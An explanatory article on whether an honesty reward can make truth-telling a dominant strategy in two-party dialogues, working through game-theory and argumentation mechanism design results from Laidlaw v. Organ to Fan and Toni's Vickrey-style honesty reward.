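# Can a reward for honesty make truth-telling a dominant strategy in a two-party dialogue, and how large must it be?

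## What would it mean for honesty to be a dominant strategy in a dialogue?

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce the result the rule-maker wants, which is often that they tell the truth. When two parties talk before a decision, each knows things the other does not, and either may do better by withholding or inventing information. A designer, who sets the rules of the dialogue and pays any rewards, can add a payment that changes these incentives. In the strongest case, the payment makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that neither party can do better by any other choice, whatever the other party does.

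A tobacco sale in New Orleans, described in the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), shows the problem. On the night of 18 February 1815, news reached the city that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Hector Organ, who had been bargaining to buy 111 hogsheads (large casks) of tobacco, heard it the next morning. Soon after sunrise he called on Francis Girault, a partner in the selling firm. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ kept silent, and they closed the deal at $7,544.69. The news then raised the tobacco's value by 30 to 50 per cent.

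Organ's silence was therefore worth between about $2,260 and $3,770, assuming that Girault would have asked for the new price had he known. If a third party had offered Organ $4,000 to tell Girault what he knew, telling would have paid better than silence. An offer of $2,000 would have been too small to change his choice.

### Honesty, hiding and fabricating

An honest party states everything relevant that it holds and nothing that it does not hold. What a party holds may be a belief, a preference or an argument, depending on the subject of the dialogue. Hiding means withholding a relevant statement that one holds, and fabricating means making a statement that one does not hold. Organ hid the news from Girault, and he would have fabricated if he had told him that the peace talks had collapsed.

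In *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2016) count an agent (a party to the dialogue, whether a person or a program) as honest if it discloses everything it holds that is relevant to the claim under discussion. It need not disclose the rest of what it knows. Fan and Toni's *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry* gives an example from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which two jurors are weighing the evidence against a boy accused of murder. One juror holds that the second witness is not believable if that witness has poor eyesight. The other juror knows that the witness has poor eyesight and is blond. Honesty requires the other juror to mention the witness's eyesight but not the hair color.

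The same work turns the definition into a score. An agent loses one point for each relevant item it holds that never comes out in the dialogue, and one point for each item that comes out but that it does not hold. The second count includes items the other party contributes, which the agent cannot control. The second juror would lose a point for keeping quiet about the eyesight or for inventing a flaw in the testimony. An agent with this score as its payoff cares about disclosure for its own sake. Organ cared instead about the price of tobacco, and agents like him, who value a dialogue for what it leads to, are the ones for whom a reward might matter.

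A rule against fabricating arguments does not necessarily stop agents from hiding them. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, assume an external verifier who can check whether an agent could make a given argument, and who expels any agent caught inventing one. They compare this to a court that discredits all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. The verifier removes the motive to fabricate, but does nothing about a witness who holds back evidence against the defendant because it would also damage the witness's own character. Rahwan and Larson call this sort of lie "almost impossible to detect in practice". To catch an omission, the verifier would have to know which arguments the agent held, which is the private information that made the dialogue necessary.

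The law of sales has also treated silence differently from lying. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, Chief Justice Marshall held that the buyer had no duty to pass on his news, but the ruling did not extend to deliberate misrepresentation. The moral question is much older. Notes to the U.S. Supreme Court report cite Cicero's example of a corn merchant who reaches Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships full of corn are close behind. The Stoic Diogenes thought the merchant could sell at the high price without mentioning the ships, while his pupil Antipater thought this contrary to good faith. A designer can try to make silence unprofitable without settling that dispute.

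An incentive to disclose information also does not necessarily make agents truthful. If a designer paid them a small sum for every statement, they would have a reason to stop withholding information, but also a reason to make things up.

### Dominance and equilibrium

Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose between honesty and hiding. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented for illustration.

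| | B is honest | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A hides | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Consider A first. If B is honest, A gets 3 from honesty and 2 from hiding. If B hides, A gets 1 either way. Honesty is never worse for A and is sometimes better, so it is a dominant strategy. In the notation of Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, slightly simplified, a strategy s* is dominant for an agent if

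u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every alternative s of its own and every strategy t of the other party,

where u is the agent's payoff. If the inequality is strict (> in place of ≥) throughout, the strategy is strictly dominant. A's honesty falls short of that because of the tie in the right-hand column.

Definitions of dominance differ in how they treat ties. Rahwan and Larson call any strategy that meets the condition above "weakly dominant", while many other writers reserve that phrase for a strategy that is also strictly better in at least one case. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course slides, *Dominant Strategies*, use "very weakly" dominates when the two strategies may tie in every case. The difference matters because, in the loosest sense, honesty and lying are both dominant strategies for an agent who receives the same payoff whatever happens. Below, "dominant" allows ties and "strictly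 dominant" rules them out.

B, unlike A, has no dominant strategy, because its best choice depends on what A does. Hiding always gives B 2, while honesty gives it 3 if A is honest and 1 if A hides. If B assigns probability p to A being honest, its expected payoff from honesty is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. This exceeds 2 only when p is greater than 1/2, so B should be honest only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be honest.

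A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing strategy alone. Honesty by both agents is a Nash equilibrium of this game, but so is hiding by both, because B would lose by switching to honesty and A would gain nothing. If a designer can guarantee only that honesty is an equilibrium, the agents may still both hide.

Rahwan and Larson (2009) describe a couple, Alice and Brian, who face a sharper form of this difficulty. Alice wants to go to the ballet and Brian to a soccer match, but each would rather go to the other's event than stay home. Each also has an argument that the other cannot answer. Alice can say that she is too sick to be outdoors, and Brian can say that his ex-wife, whom Alice cannot stand, will be at the ballet. If both use these arguments, they rule out both events and stay home. The game has four pure-strategy Nash equilibria, two ending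 at the ballet and two at the soccer match, and in each one at least one partner withholds an argument. Whether Alice should mention her illness depends on what she expects Brian to say.

Dominance is the stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on any such expectation. An agent with a dominant strategy need not know the other party's preferences or even believe that the other party is rational. Nash equilibrium, as Rahwan and Larson point out, implicitly assumes that agents know each other's preferences. Bayes-Nash equilibrium relaxes this by assuming instead that the agents share a set of probabilities about what each of them might privately know or want, but they still need to predict each other's behaviour. Strangers in a single conversation may lack those probabilities and be unable to predict each other. However, many situations have no dominant strategy, as B's case shows.

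A payment can make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose the designer gives B an extra 1 whenever B is honest. B then gets 4 from honesty if A is honest and 2 if A hides, while hiding gives B 2 in both cases, so honesty is weakly dominant. With a payment of exactly 1, mutual hiding is still an equilibrium because each agent is indifferent when the other hides. Any larger payment makes honesty strictly dominant for B and removes that equilibrium.

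### Mechanisms and the second-price auction

A mechanism is the set of rules a designer lays down. It specifies which actions each agent may take, and its outcome rule assigns an outcome to every combination of actions, including who pays whom if money is involved. An agent's type is its private information, such as its payoffs or the arguments it could put forward. In the tobacco sale, Organ's type was whether he had heard the news, his actions were telling and keeping quiet, and the outcome was a sale at one price or another. The imagined $4,000 is a payment added to the rules of that sale.

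In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its type. In the debates that Rahwan and Larson study, each agent puts forward a set of arguments, and honesty means putting forward all the arguments it has. A theorem called the revelation principle explains why theorists pay so much attention to direct mechanisms. If a complicated set of rules leads agents to a desired outcome through dominant strategies, the designer could instead ask each agent for its type and carry out the best strategy for that type on the agent's behalf. A false report would only cause the designer to carry out the wrong strategy, so truthful reporting is dominant in the new mechanism. Real institutions seldom work this way. Rahwan and Larson (2009) mention that the designer would have to do heavy computation and that agents may not want to reveal everything about themselves.

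The second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, is the standard example of a mechanism that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. Bidders submit sealed bids for a single item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder's type is how much they value the item, and an honest bid equals that value.

Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder, and let h be the highest rival bid. If the bidder bids 100, it wins whenever h is below 100, pays h, and gains 100 − h. If h is above 100, it loses the auction and gains nothing. Bidding 80 instead changes the result only when h is between 80 and 100. If h is 90, the bidder loses the auction and misses a gain of 10. Bidding 120 changes the result only when h is between 100 and 120. If h is 110, the bidder wins but pays 110 for something worth 100 to it, so it is 10 worse off. In all other cases the false bid leads to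 the same result as the honest one, so honest bidding is dominant, although it often only ties.

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid. If the winner paid its own bid, a bidder who valued the item at 100 would gain nothing by bidding 100. It would want to bid less, and how much less would depend on its guess about its rivals.

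Honesty would also stop being a dominant strategy if the winner paid the third-highest bid. If two rivals bid 110 and 70, an honest bid of 100 loses, whereas a bid of 120 wins the painting for 70, a gain of 30. But if the rivals bid 110 and 105, the same bid of 120 wins at 105, a loss of 5. The best bid again depends on what others do. A payment rule can therefore fail by charging the winner too little as well as too much. Even under the second-price rule, bidders who collude can gain by holding down the second-highest bid.

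### Three payments for honesty

The extra 1 for B in the table assumed that the designer could see whether B was honest. In a real dialogue the designer usually cannot, so the payment has to depend on something else. Writers on the subject use at least three different arrangements that might be called a reward for honesty.

One possible reward is a payment for a report that someone later finds to be true. This would have been feasible in New Orleans, because a public handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock that same morning. A sponsor could have promised Organ a sum for reporting the news, payable once the handbill appeared. The arrangement works only if someone eventually checks the facts, at least occasionally.

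Another is a payment for agreeing with someone else's report. A sponsor with no way to check the news could have separately questioned Organ and the man who told him about it, and paid both if their answers matched. No one has to know the truth to decide the payment, but the sponsor needs a second informant, and two people who gave the same false answer would also be paid.

The third arrangement ties the payment to how the dialogue ends. The sponsor might have promised Organ a fixed sum if his talk with Girault ended without a sale. This requires no fact-checking or second witness, since anyone can see whether the parties reached a deal. The payment compensates an agent for what it stands to lose by speaking up. Fan and Toni (2016) propose such an "honesty reward", which they modelled on the Vickrey auction. An agent receives it when the dialogue does not confirm the claim under discussion.

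However, a payment of this third kind rewards a particular ending to the dialogue, which an agent might also reach by hiding information or fabricating it. Organ could have collected his fixed sum by telling Girault the news or by telling him any lie that spoiled the sale. We therefore need to establish under what conditions the payment makes honesty a dominant strategy for both parties, and how large it must be.

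## When does an agent gain by hiding or inventing arguments?

Without a reward for honesty, an agent's best strategy depends on how its statements change the outcome. The most detailed work on this question is "argumentation mechanism design", which Rahwan and Larson began in 2008. It treats a dialogue as a pool of arguments, to which each agent contributes some or all of the arguments it has. The designer applies a fixed rule to decide which ones to accept. No money changes hands, and the agents care only about which arguments the designer accepts.

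### Hiding one argument to win another

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard model of such a pool in 1995. It leaves out the content of the arguments and records only which ones defeat which, so it can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each argument to every argument it defeats.

A cautious designer accepts only the "grounded extension" of the graph. To find it, the designer accepts every argument that has no defeater, rejects the arguments they defeat, sets both groups aside and repeats with the rest. Once every remaining argument has a defeater, the designer rejects them all. So if two arguments defeat each other and no other argument affects them, the designer accepts neither.

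*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives an example in which an agent gains by hiding an argument. Four arguments form a chain: a1 defeats a2, a2 defeats a3, and a3 defeats a4. Agent x holds a1 and a4, and wants only a4 accepted. Two other agents hold a2 and a3.

An invented case may make the chain easier to follow. A company is choosing a builder, and x wants it to hire a firm called Harlow's:

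- a4: Harlow's is the cheapest, so the company should hire it.
- a3: Harlow's finished its last job three months late.
- a2: The client on that job says it finished on time.
- a1: That client is the owner's brother, so his word is worth little.

If everyone discloses everything, the designer accepts a1 and rejects a2. That leaves no accepted argument against a3, so the designer accepts it and rejects a4, and x loses. If x hides the true argument about the brother, which would discredit a witness useful to x, the designer accepts a2, rejects a3 and accepts a4, so x wins.

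The example also works with two parties, since one opponent could hold both a2 and a3. The table shows whether x wins a4 in each case.

| Opponent discloses | x discloses a1 and a4 | x hides a1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | wins | wins |
| a2 only | wins | wins |
| a3 only | loses | loses |
| a2 and a3 | loses | wins |

Hiding a1 is never worse for x and is better in the last row, so hiding is a dominant strategy here and honesty is not.

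### When honesty needs no reward

Rahwan and colleagues found the exact condition under which honesty is dominant for agents who each want one particular argument accepted. At first they let agents hide arguments but not invent them. Let A be the set of arguments an agent holds, f the one it wants accepted, D whatever the others disclose, and G(·) the grounded extension of a set of arguments. Honesty is dominant if and only if, for every agent, every D and every subset S of A,

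f ∉ G(A ∪ D) implies f ∉ G((A \ S) ∪ D).

The condition is that whenever an agent loses by disclosing all its arguments, it would also lose by hiding any of them. This nearly restates the definition of dominance, and Rahwan and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply in practice.

They therefore also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. Honesty is dominant if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats f, the argument it wants accepted. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second. In the chain, three arrows lead from a1 to a4, so a1 indirectly defeats a4. The proof adds an agent's arguments to the pool one at a time. An extra argument can remove f from the grounded extension only if it directly or indirectly defeats f, so an agent with no such argument never loses by disclosing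 one more.

An agent can rely on this condition without knowing which arguments the other party holds. It only needs to know that no chain of defeats could lead from its own arguments to the one it cares about. However, the condition covers only agents who hold nothing damaging to their own case, and they have little reason to hide anything. It doesn't cover Organ, the tobacco buyer, because he had news of the peace, which undermined the price he wanted to pay.

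Some agents lose nothing by revealing arguments that damage their case. Rahwan and colleagues add to the chain an argument a5, which x also holds and which defeats a3. In the builder case, a5 might be a dated completion certificate. The designer now rejects a3 whether or not a2 is accepted, so x wins a4 even after discrediting the client, and hiding a1 brings no benefit.

The conditions also depend on what the agents want. In their earlier paper, Rahwan and Larson studied agents who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, like politicians who lose face whenever one of their arguments fails. Such an agent gains nothing by hiding a1 in the four-argument chain, because it loses a1 and wins only a4. But x does gain by hiding a1 if it holds another argument that a3 also defeats, because it then loses one accepted argument and wins two.

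Rahwan and Larson proved that honesty is dominant for these agents if none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. They also state the converse, that honesty is dominant only under this condition. The four-argument chain appears to be a counterexample to the converse, because a1 indirectly defeats a4, yet x cannot get more of its arguments accepted by hiding either one, whatever the other agents disclose.

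### Inventing arguments

So far, the outside verifier described earlier has kept agents from making arguments up. Rahwan and colleagues then remove the verifier and let agents put forward any argument in the model, whether they hold it or not. The exact condition keeps its form, except that an honest agent must now do at least as well as it would with any set of arguments at all, instead of any subset of its own. The simpler condition acquires a second part. One argument indirectly defends another if a path with an even number of arrows leads from the first to the second, as from a2 to a4. For honesty to be dominant, it is now enough that

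- no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats the one it wants accepted, and
- every argument that could defend the one an agent wants accepted is an argument that agent already holds.

Suppose x holds only a4 and the opponent discloses a3. x loses if it is honest, but wins if it invents a2, the argument that the client says the job finished on time. The first part holds because x has nothing to hide, but the second part fails because x lacks an argument that would help it.

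The second part is very demanding because it requires that no invented argument would help the agent. Almost anyone in a real dispute can think of a fact that would help if it were true, so without a verifier or a payment, this result guarantees honesty only in unusual cases. The opponent might know that the invented client is the owner's brother and say so, but a dominant strategy has to be best even when the opponent has no reply.

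### Less cautious rules for accepting arguments

The grounded extension often leaves a question undecided. A bolder designer could use "preferred extensions", which are the largest sets of arguments that don't defeat each other and that answer every outside defeater. If two arguments defeat each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, so the designer has to choose. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that no fixed rule can always make this choice without favouring particular agents or arguments, so an unbiased designer must sometimes choose at random.

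Choosing a preferred extension at random gives agents new reasons to hide arguments. In an example with seven agents, one agent holds arguments B and F and wants F accepted. B does not defeat F even indirectly, so the agent would have no reason to hide B under the grounded rule. The graph has three preferred extensions if everyone is honest and two if the agent hides B, and in both cases only one contains F. If the designer picks each extension with equal probability, hiding B raises the agent's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2.

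Pan and colleagues found a condition that makes honesty dominant under random choice when agents can only hide arguments. There must be no path, in either direction, between the argument an agent wants accepted and the agent's other arguments. The other arguments then don't affect whether the agent wins, so the result is of little use for disputes in which a party holds relevant evidence.

The difficulty goes away if the designer accepts a single cautious set drawn from the arguments that all the preferred extensions share. For two rules of this kind, Pan and colleagues find the same simple conditions for hiding and inventing arguments as for the grounded extension. Their results suggest that a designer who wants honesty should avoid rules that allow several verdicts, although this leaves more questions undecided.

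A profitable lie may also be hard to find. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, study a two-player dialogue in which a player must decide at each turn what to put forward to prove or disprove a claim. They show that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The result offers limited protection against dishonesty because it concerns the hardest cases, and in a short dialogue like the one about the builder, x would see at once what to leave out.

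### Dishonest claims in a debate

In their work on argumentation mechanism design, Rahwan and colleagues and Pan and colleagues have all agents disclose their arguments at once. Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, considers two players who take turns and may each use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Sakama (2013) presents a later version in *Debate Games in Logic Programming* and uses a criminal trial to illustrate the temptation to argue dishonestly.

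The prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence answers that the testimony is not credible because it was dark. An honest prosecutor has no reply left and loses, but a dishonest one can deny that it was dark by claiming that a light at the victim's apartment lit up the suspect, even though he knows the light was broken.

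The prosecutor in this example reaches a false conclusion by leaving out the fact that the light was broken, not by inventing facts. The apartment did have a light, and a working light would have made the scene bright, so a verifier who checked each of the prosecutor's statements separately would find nothing wrong. In Sakama's 2013 version, players build their claims only from rules they hold or have heard from the opponent, so every dishonest claim depends on ignoring something of this kind. If none of the players' rules has an "unless" clause, as in "a light makes the scene bright unless it is broken", dishonest claims are impossible.

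Sakama also ranks the ways of being dishonest. On this account, a player does best to make an honest claim and has an incentive to lie only when no honest claim is available. It should then prefer a conclusion that its beliefs leave open, then one that it does not believe but that is consistent with its beliefs, and only then one that contradicts them.

One result is that a player wins by being honest if their initial knowledge includes everything the opponent knows and more. The players tempted to lie are therefore those who know less than their opponents and those in debates where each side knows something the other does not. In the latter case, neither side is sure to win honestly.

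### Catching an agent that hides something

Sakama also discusses how a player can detect an opponent's dishonest arguments. But according to Takahashi and Yokohama's *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, Sakama's model has no procedure for accusing the other player of lying or for answering the accusation. Their own model has such a procedure for accusations of hiding. Each agent has its own arguments and a prediction of what the other agent knows. If an agent hears a claim that it thinks the speaker has reason to doubt, it can voice a suspicion, and the speaker must answer at once.

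In their example, Alice wants Bob to join her in applying to Professor Charlie's laboratory, and tells him that Charlie is generous. Bob dislikes strict professors. He knows that Charlie is strict and that Alice knows it too, so he accuses her of hiding it. Alice replies that Charlie can't be strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. Bob has heard that some students failed, so he accuses her again. If Alice has no answer, the dialogue ends and Bob regards her as dishonest.

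Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an agent who makes an honest argument can always answer a suspicion about it. The proof assumes that Bob never thinks Alice knows something she doesn't. Without this assumption, he might accuse her of hiding something she had never heard of, and she might be unable to answer.

A dishonest agent can sometimes clear suspicion too. In another version of the story, Alice dismisses the failures as a rumour and says that the notice board shows everyone passed. She knows of an argument against this, but Bob doesn't know that she does, so he stops suspecting her. Bob can catch her only as far as he can predict what she knows, so this method would detect very little between strangers who know little about each other's knowledge.

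### Agents who value honesty for its own sake

Fan and Toni instead model agents that seek or pool information and do not care who wins. An agent loses one point for each relevant item it holds that is never stated in the dialogue, and one for each item that is stated but that it does not hold.

Fan and Toni's *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* had already defined strategies for choosing what to say in such dialogues. In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), agents exchange rules, assumptions and the statements that would contradict those assumptions. An agent with the "thorough" strategy discloses everything it holds that is relevant to the claim under discussion. Fan and Toni prove that this strategy is dominant in an inquiry, where two agents want to know whether a claim holds up against everything they jointly know. They had proved a similar result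 for persuasion dialogues in 2012, under specific conditions.

Their 2015 paper recommends a less open strategy for answering a question. When one agent only asks and the other answers, the answerer's dominant strategy is to disclose the rules and assumptions that support the claim, but not the statements that would contradict those assumptions. The score for this type of dialogue doesn't penalise the omission. If honesty means stating everything relevant, an answerer who follows this strategy and leaves out a known objection is hiding it.

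Honesty in an inquiry is a dominant strategy almost by construction, because an agent loses a point for each relevant item it withholds and each item it invents. But this result depends on treating the other party's statements as fixed. In a live exchange, disclosing one item might prompt the other party to add three that the agent does not hold. The agent would then lose three points by disclosing the item, but only one by withholding it.

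Fan and Toni's score also leaves out any wish to win. The following calculation, which is not theirs, adds one. Suppose that the juror in *Twelve Angry Men* who knows about the second witness's poor eyesight wants a conviction and values it at 3 points. If this juror mentions the eyesight, the case against the boy collapses, and the juror loses no points for dishonesty but gets no conviction, for a total of 0. If the juror keeps quiet, they lose 1 point but secure the conviction, for a total of 3 − 1 = 2. The other juror's contributions affect both totals equally, so they don't change which is higher. Honesty is no longer the best strategy, even though the juror dislikes hiding things as much as before.

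More generally, let G be the gain from lying, meaning what a successful lie brings the agent beyond what honesty would, before any penalty. Let c be the penalty per item, and k the number of items the agent must hide or invent for the lie to succeed. Lying then brings G − ck more than honesty does, so honesty is at least as good only if

c ≥ G/k.

The juror has to hide only one item, so the penalty must be at least 3. At 3 the juror is indifferent, and above 3 the juror strictly prefers to speak. If the lie required hiding two items, a penalty of 1.5 per item would be enough. But a dominant strategy must be best whatever the other party says, so the penalty must be large enough to deter the successful lie that hides or invents the fewest items. Where hiding or inventing a single item can decide the outcome, the penalty for that item must cover the whole gain from lying.

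In Fan and Toni's 2015 model, this penalty is part of the agents' own preferences, so a designer cannot raise it for an agent who cares more about winning. The designer would also have to know about the eyesight already to deduct 3 points from the juror for silence. Fan and Toni's 2016 honesty reward avoids this problem because it depends on how the dialogue ends.

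## How does an honesty reward make truthful dialogue dominant?

Fan and Toni's 2016 model has two agents who face a joint decision and know only their own payoffs. It has three layers. The bottom layer is the decision itself, called the underlying game. The middle layer is a dialogue in which the agents test one claim about that game, such as that a particular outcome is best for both of them. The top layer treats the dialogue as a second game, in which each agent chooses whether to be honest. The honesty reward is part of this second game and does not change the payoffs of the underlying game.

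### The dinner party

In Fan and Toni's example, a couple is planning a dinner party. The husband will buy meat or fish, and the wife will buy red or white wine. His payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fish | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each player knows what the other could buy but not what the other would like. The game has two Nash equilibria, meat with red wine and fish with white. If she buys red, for instance, his payoff would fall by 2 if he switched from meat to fish.

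The first kind of claim the couple can test is that an outcome gives both of them their highest payoff. Let π_A(a, b) be A's payoff when A does a and B does b. The outcome (a*, b*) is jointly best if, for every a and b,

π_A(a*, b*) ≥ π_A(a, b) and π_B(a*, b*) ≥ π_B(a, b).

No outcome of the dinner party is best for both of them, because he gets the most from meat with red wine and she gets the most from fish with white wine.

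Fan and Toni call an outcome that is best for both players a "dominant solution", which is easy to confuse with a pair of dominant strategies. The stag hunt, an example in *Representing pure Nash equilibria in argumentation* (Yun, Vesic and Oren, 2022), shows the difference. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they split up, the one hunting stag gets 1 and the other gets 3. Hunting stag together is best for both, but neither has a dominant strategy, because each does better to hunt whatever the other hunts. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner has a dominant strategy, to confess, but no outcome is best for both.

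The older term "common interests" is closer to Fan and Toni's condition. Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, say that a game has common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. Fan and Toni's condition is slightly looser because it allows ties.

### Testing a claim

A claim stands unless someone objects to it. Both agents know the general rule that an outcome is not jointly best if either of them prefers another. Each agent then adds its own preferences, which only it can know.

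Suppose the husband claims that meat and red wine is jointly best. The claim could be false in six ways, because either spouse might prefer any of the three other dinners. In Fan and Toni's version of the conversation, the wife raises the possibility that he would prefer meat with white wine, and he raises the other five. Meat and red is his favourite, so he has no other preference to report, but she says that she prefers fish and white. Neither has anything to add, so the dialogue ends and the claim fails. The husband now knows that she prefers fish and white to meat and red, but not by how much, because the agents state preferences and never payoffs.

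He cannot answer her objection, because in this type of argumentation one attacks an argument through its assumptions, and a plain statement of preference has none. One objection therefore defeats the claim. He also cannot block the objection by keeping quiet, because she knows the general rule too and can supply every step herself.

The rules of the dialogue do not prevent lying. The wife could hide her preference for fish and white, and the husband could fabricate a preference for some other dinner. But if both are honest, the dialogue reaches the right verdict. Fan and Toni proved in earlier work on inquiry that two honest agents reach the same conclusion as they would by pooling their knowledge. Here the pooled knowledge includes all of both spouses' preferences, so a claim survives an honest dialogue exactly when the outcome is jointly best.

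### What each agent receives

The next step is to give self-interested agents a reason to be honest. Fan and Toni assume that if the claim stands, each agent receives its payoff from the claimed outcome, as if the couple went on to serve that dinner. If the claim fails, each agent receives its honesty reward, W. Agent A's utility from the dialogue is therefore

- π_A(claim) if nobody objects,
- W_A if anybody objects.

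The honesty reward W equals v2, the agent's second-highest distinct payoff in the underlying game. The husband's distinct payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, so his reward is 1. The wife's reward is also 1.

Without the reward, a party can do worse by being honest. If a failed claim earned nothing, the wife would get 0 by objecting to meat and red and 1 by hiding her objection. With a reward of 1, she gains nothing by hiding it. Fan and Toni also show that no reward smaller than v2 is enough in general.

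The name "honesty reward" is a little misleading, because both agents receive W whenever the claim fails, whether or not they were honest. The payment encourages honesty only because of its size. An agent who fabricates an objection gets the same amount as one who states a real one, and an agent who hides an objection also gets it if the other agent objects.

### The proof in four cases

Fan and Toni's main theorem is that with this reward, honesty is a dominant strategy for both agents. Their proof divides claims into four cases, according to whether the claimed outcome is best for both agents, only one of them, or neither. An agent has a true objection only if some other outcome would be better for it. A dishonest agent therefore hides its objection if it has one and fabricates one if it does not. The table shows what happens to the claim in each case.

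| Claim is best for | Both honest | Only A dishonest | Only B dishonest | Both dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | stands | fails | fails | fails |
| B only | fails | stands | fails | fails |
| A only | fails | fails | stands | fails |
| neither | fails | fails | fails | stands |

Suppose the claim is best for both agents. Neither has a true objection, so an honest agent stays silent. If both are silent, the claim stands and each gets v1, its highest payoff. An agent who fabricates an objection instead gets only v2. If the other agent fabricates an objection, the claim fails anyway, and the first gets v2 whether or not it objects. Honesty is therefore better when the other agent is silent and equally good when the other fabricates. The dinner party has no claim of this kind, but it would if the wife's payoffs matched the husband's. Either of them would then lose 1 by fabricating an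 objection to meat and red.

If the claim is best for B only, A has a true objection and B has none. If A objects, it gets v2 whatever B does. If A hides the objection, it gets v2 when B fabricates one and the claim's value to A when B stays silent. That value is at most v2 because the claim is not A's best outcome, so A never gains by hiding. If A objects, B gets v2 whether it fabricates an objection or stays silent. If A hides its objection, B gets v1 by staying silent and v2 by fabricating, so B has no reason to fabricate.

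The same reasoning applies, with the names exchanged, when the claim is best for A only. If the husband is A, this is the case of meat and red wine. The couple's payoffs from that dialogue are:

| | Wife objects (honest) | Wife hides her objection |
|---|---|---|
| Husband is silent (honest) | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Husband fabricates an objection | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The husband does at least as well in the top row, whichever column his wife chooses. The wife does equally well in both columns.

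When the claim is best for neither agent, both have true objections. An honest agent gets v2 whatever the other does. An agent who hides its objection gets v2 if the other objects. If the other also hides its objection, the agent gets the claim's payoff, which is at most v2. For example, if both spouses kept quiet about meat with white wine, each would get 0, and either could have had 1 by objecting.

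### Objecting or staying silent

The claim stands in exactly one cell of each row in the table of four cases, because it survives only if neither agent objects. Honesty means silence in some cases and objecting in others, which is why that cell moves from row to row. If we describe the agents' choices as objecting and staying silent, the four cases become one. A's payoff is then:

| | B is silent | B objects |
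|---|---|---|
| A is silent | π_A(claim) | W |
| A objects | W | W |

If B objects, A gets W either way. If B is silent, A gets the claim's payoff by staying silent or W by objecting. Silence is therefore a dominant strategy for A if the claim pays A at least W, and objecting is dominant if the claim pays A at most W.

To be honest, A must stay silent when the claim yields v1 and object when it yields v2 or less. If W equals v2, these choices also maximize A's payoff. A claim that yields v1 gives A more than W, so A should stay silent. Any other claim gives A no more than W, so A can object without loss.

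This shorter argument takes B's choice as given, so it assumes that nothing A says affects whether B objects. It does not require that there be only two agents. Yun and colleagues point out that Fan and Toni consider only two-player games, but the right-hand column could also represent an objection from any of several other agents.

The comparison with a fixed number explains the resemblance to the Vickrey auction. An agent's words affect whether the claim stands but not how much the agent receives either way, just as a winning bid does not set the price. The resemblance is limited because the auction price comes from a rival's bid, while W comes from the agent's own payoffs, which a designer would have to find out. Fan and Toni leave open whether there is a closer connection.

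Voting theory has a rule with the same structure. *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2017) discusses a "status-quo rule", under which a new alternative replaces the status quo only if every voter prefers it. No voter can gain by misreporting a preference under this rule. In the dialogue, the claim is the new alternative and the payment of W to each agent is the status quo. The two also treat ties the same way. When W equals v2, an honest agent stays silent only if it strictly prefers the claim to W, and the voting rule likewise requires a strict preference from every voter.

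Lahiri and Pramanik also note a drawback of the rule. If one voter is indifferent and all the others want the change, the status quo remains, even though the change would benefit the others and harm no one. This happens to the couple when they discuss meat and red wine. The wife gets 1 whether the claim stands or fails, while the husband gets 2 if it stands and 1 if it fails. Her honest objection therefore lowers his payoff by 1 without raising hers.

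*Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) studies a similar rule with side payments. A group adopts a reform only if it is worth at least a certain amount to each member, and each member then pays that amount. The amounts are fixed in advance and can differ between members, and some can be negative, so that a member who dislikes the reform is compensated. Each member again compares its own value for the change with a number it cannot influence. However, these amounts add up to zero, so the members compensate one another. Fan and Toni's agents both receive W when a claim fails, so if W is money, someone outside the dialogue has to provide it.

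### Ties

In the dialogue about meat and red wine, the wife's payoff is 1 whichever strategies she and her husband choose. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for her, but so is hiding her objection. If she hides it and her husband is honest, the couple wrongly conclude that meat and red wine is best for both of them. The theorem shows that she cannot gain from this lie, but it gives her no reason to avoid it.

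Such a tie arises whenever the claim is worth exactly v2 to an agent. If it is worth less than v2, as meat with white wine is to both spouses, an agent who hides an objection is worse off when the other agent is silent. The honesty reward is therefore weakest when the claim is an agent's second-best outcome.

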